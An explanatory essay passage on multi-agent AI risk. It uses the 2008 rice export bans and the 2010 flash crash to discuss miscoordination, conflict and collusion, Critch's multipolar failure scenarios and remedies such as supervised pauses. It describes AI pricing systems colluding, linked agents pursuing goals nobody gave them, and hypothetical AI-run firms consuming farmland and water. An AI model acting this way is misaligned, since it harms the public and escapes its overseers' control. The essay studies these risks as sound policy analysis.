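But better information might have calmed the rice market. Prices began to fall in May 2008 after news that Japan might sell some of its stockpile of imported rice, though it shipped hardly any. AI could estimate stocks from satellite images and trade records, and show each minister what would happen if every country banned exports. It could also draft an agreement under which each country keeps exporting as long as the others do. However, governments would still have an incentive to protect voters at home. India banned exports of ordinary white rice in July 2023, even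 though governments had set up the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011 to pool figures on harvests and stocks.

The "flash crash" in the US financial markets shows what can happen when software reacts to software. On 6 May 2010, share prices that were already falling dropped by another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. According to the two US market regulators, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

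An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed. The exchange could stop the spiral without first finding out who had caused it, which nobody could do for rice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such problems into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible aims fail to fit their actions together, as when two relief agencies send rice to the same port and none to the next. Conflict occurs when agents' interests differ, as in the export bans. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when grain sellers' pricing software learns to keep prices high. The paper also lists seven factors that make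 these failures more likely, and the table applies them to the grain trade.

| Risk factor | How it could appear in the grain trade |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A government hides how much rice it has in store |
| Network effects | One ministry's wrong forecast enters forty others |
| Selection pressures | Ministries replace cautious systems with ones that buy faster |
| Destabilising dynamics | Bans raise prices, and higher prices cause more bans |
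| Commitment and trust | An exporter cannot prove that it will keep selling |
| Emergent agency | Linked systems pursue an aim that no ministry gave them |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker misleads one system in order to influence the others |

Emergent agency may sound the least realistic, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in a way that nobody had planned.

### Who is responsible when anyone could fill the role

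There may be no single culprit to blame when a spiral begins. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this point in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes several scenarios in which AI destroys humanity without any one person or machine being the cause. An agent-agnostic process is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", according to a passage quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. Critch's clearest examples are wars and economies.

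Roughly, the argument is that some processes depend more on roles, such as buyer, seller or general, than on the particular people or machines filling them. Competition replaces participants who act too slowly or stop, so the process continues. If the process harms people, correcting or removing one participant changes little. AI makes this more dangerous because it can fill more of the roles and work faster than people can object.

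In one of Critch's stories, companies hand their management to AI to keep up with their rivals. These companies trade more and more with one another, and their boards can no longer tell whether they serve people or merely keep them content. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

One objection is that an AI system that faithfully served its owner would warn them and help negotiate a way out, because the owners need water too. Human traders already compete fiercely without producing this result. The story therefore needs either systems that serve their owners badly or owners who fail to reach an agreement. The rice crisis shows that agreement can fail. Every minister might prefer a world without bans, but none wants to be the only one to lift theirs. Critch's boards face a similar choice if regular meetings with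 their AI manager slow a company down and competitors have stopped holding them.

Drexler is more optimistic about competition, arguing that it gives leaders little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. This may be true of a minister who decides once a year how much grain to store, but it is less convincing for decisions where a delay of minutes loses the deal. If a leader keeps only the annual decision, thousands of smaller ones made by AI may already have determined its outcome.

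A process can be harmless even if anyone can fill its roles. In an ordinary market, if a baker retires, another opens a bakery, and the town still has bread although nobody planned it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's idea, explains that the idea directs attention to the structure of a market, such as monopolies, regulation and unions, instead of to what particular firms do. On this reading, the way to prevent harm is to change the rules under which everyone competes. Countries have done this for centuries, for example by banning child labour so that no factory owner loses business by refusing to employ children.

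Outcomes in a bureaucracy also depend on the roles people fill. Replacing the Indiana call-centre workers who recommended early refusals would probably have changed little if their successors had faced the same targets. But a bureaucracy has someone in charge, while the world rice market does not. In Indiana, the state could change the targets or end the contract, and eventually it did.

Some participants in a market are also harder to replace than others. If a small exporter had kept selling in 2008, hardly anyone would have noticed, but India's decision affected the whole market, and so did the prospect of sales from Japan. Critch's description therefore applies to some participants more than others. A company that supplied the model behind forty ministries' grain decisions would be hard to replace, and people could reasonably hold it responsible. Its share of the responsibility would be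 much smaller if each ministry used a different supplier. Using varied suppliers may reduce shared faults while making it harder to hold anyone to account.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Varied suppliers** reduce the chance that all agencies fail together, but by less than the number of suppliers suggests. Suppose five of the ten agencies switch to a second model that also has a 5% chance of failing. If the two models failed independently, all ten agencies would fail in 0.25% of cases instead of 5%. If the models' faults had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, all ten would fail in about 2.9% of cases. That correlation comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an agency should pay extra for a second supplier only after testing whether its errors differ.

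Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, the group's votes contained about twice as much independent information, but on one test the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On another test the mixed group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Many countries would also find it difficult to reduce their dependence on a few foreign suppliers.

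Using different models does little good if they all read the same faulty data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers that approved an action when two agreed. When they shared faulty evidence, 97.3% of decisions were unsafe, and changing only the models reduced this to 96.8%. Giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence cut it to 6.7%. The simulation had these relationships built in, so the numbers do not predict what would happen in real agencies. But for grain, a second way of estimating the harvest may help more than a second model. It would also give officials more disagreements to resolve. In the simulation, reviewers disagreed 91% of the time with separate evidence and 26% without it.

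**Limits on speed** give people time to notice a spiral. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Governments could agree that no AI system may suspend food exports without 48 hours' notice and a minister's approval. World Trade Organization rules already require many countries to give notice of such restrictions. But traders could use those two days to buy up the rice and ship it out, worsening the shortage. A delay would also be dangerous in an epidemic, so the limits should apply to actions that shift harm onto other countries, not to warnings or medical help.

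**Incident reporting** could stop a shared fault from spreading. If one agency discovers that a model misreads a common type of invoice, it could help other agencies avoid the same mistake, provided those agencies know they use the same version. Governments would therefore need a register of which systems depend on which models, including models that suppliers build into other products. Agencies may hesitate to report mistakes that embarrass a minister, and suppliers have a reason to play them down. Confidential reporting would make both more willing to report, but it would also make it harder for citizens to find out that a fault had affected them. A full register would also help attackers by showing them which systems share a model.

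**Joint tests** could reveal problems that no agency can find alone. Drexler's case for services relies partly on testing each one thoroughly before use, but a grain-buying system that passes every test alone may still start a panic when nine others react to it. Governments could let their systems trade in a simulated market and see what happens after a bad harvest. They could not test everything, because ten systems with three possible versions each can form 59,049 combinations, and suppliers may update the versions every few months. Governments might also refuse to reveal how their systems respond to a shortage, since a rival could exploit that information. The results of simulated crises have also depended heavily on the rules of the game.

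**An international body able to halt a process** would do for several countries what the exchange did for its traders. It could suspend a faulty model version, or freeze automated export decisions for three days while ministers talk. This would be the most direct remedy for a process that nobody is in charge of, but also the hardest to arrange. Governments restrict food exports because they fear hunger or unrest at home, so they would be reluctant to give outsiders the power to stop them. Powerful states could ignore an order or try to control the people who issue it. The body would also need a way to recognise a spiral early, when it still looks like a normal price rise.

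A mistaken pause would also do harm. If a pause costs €20 million and an unchecked spiral would cost €1 billion, a pause that reliably prevents the spiral is worthwhile when the chance of a spiral exceeds 2%. But the people who pay for the pause may not be the people it protects. Ministries would also need enough trained staff to make decisions while the software was off. If they had lost those staff, the pause itself could interrupt food supplies.

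Countries can sometimes halt something together without a world authority. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within about a day, and many other countries followed before the United States did. Their regulators could act separately because each had legal power over its own airspace and the aircraft were easy to identify. Governments could prepare for a faulty AI model similarly by giving a national regulator the power to suspend it and agreeing in advance to share the evidence. This would work better for a shared fault than for a spiral like the rice bans, because suspending a faulty model protects a country's own people even if no other country follows, while resuming exports alone does not.
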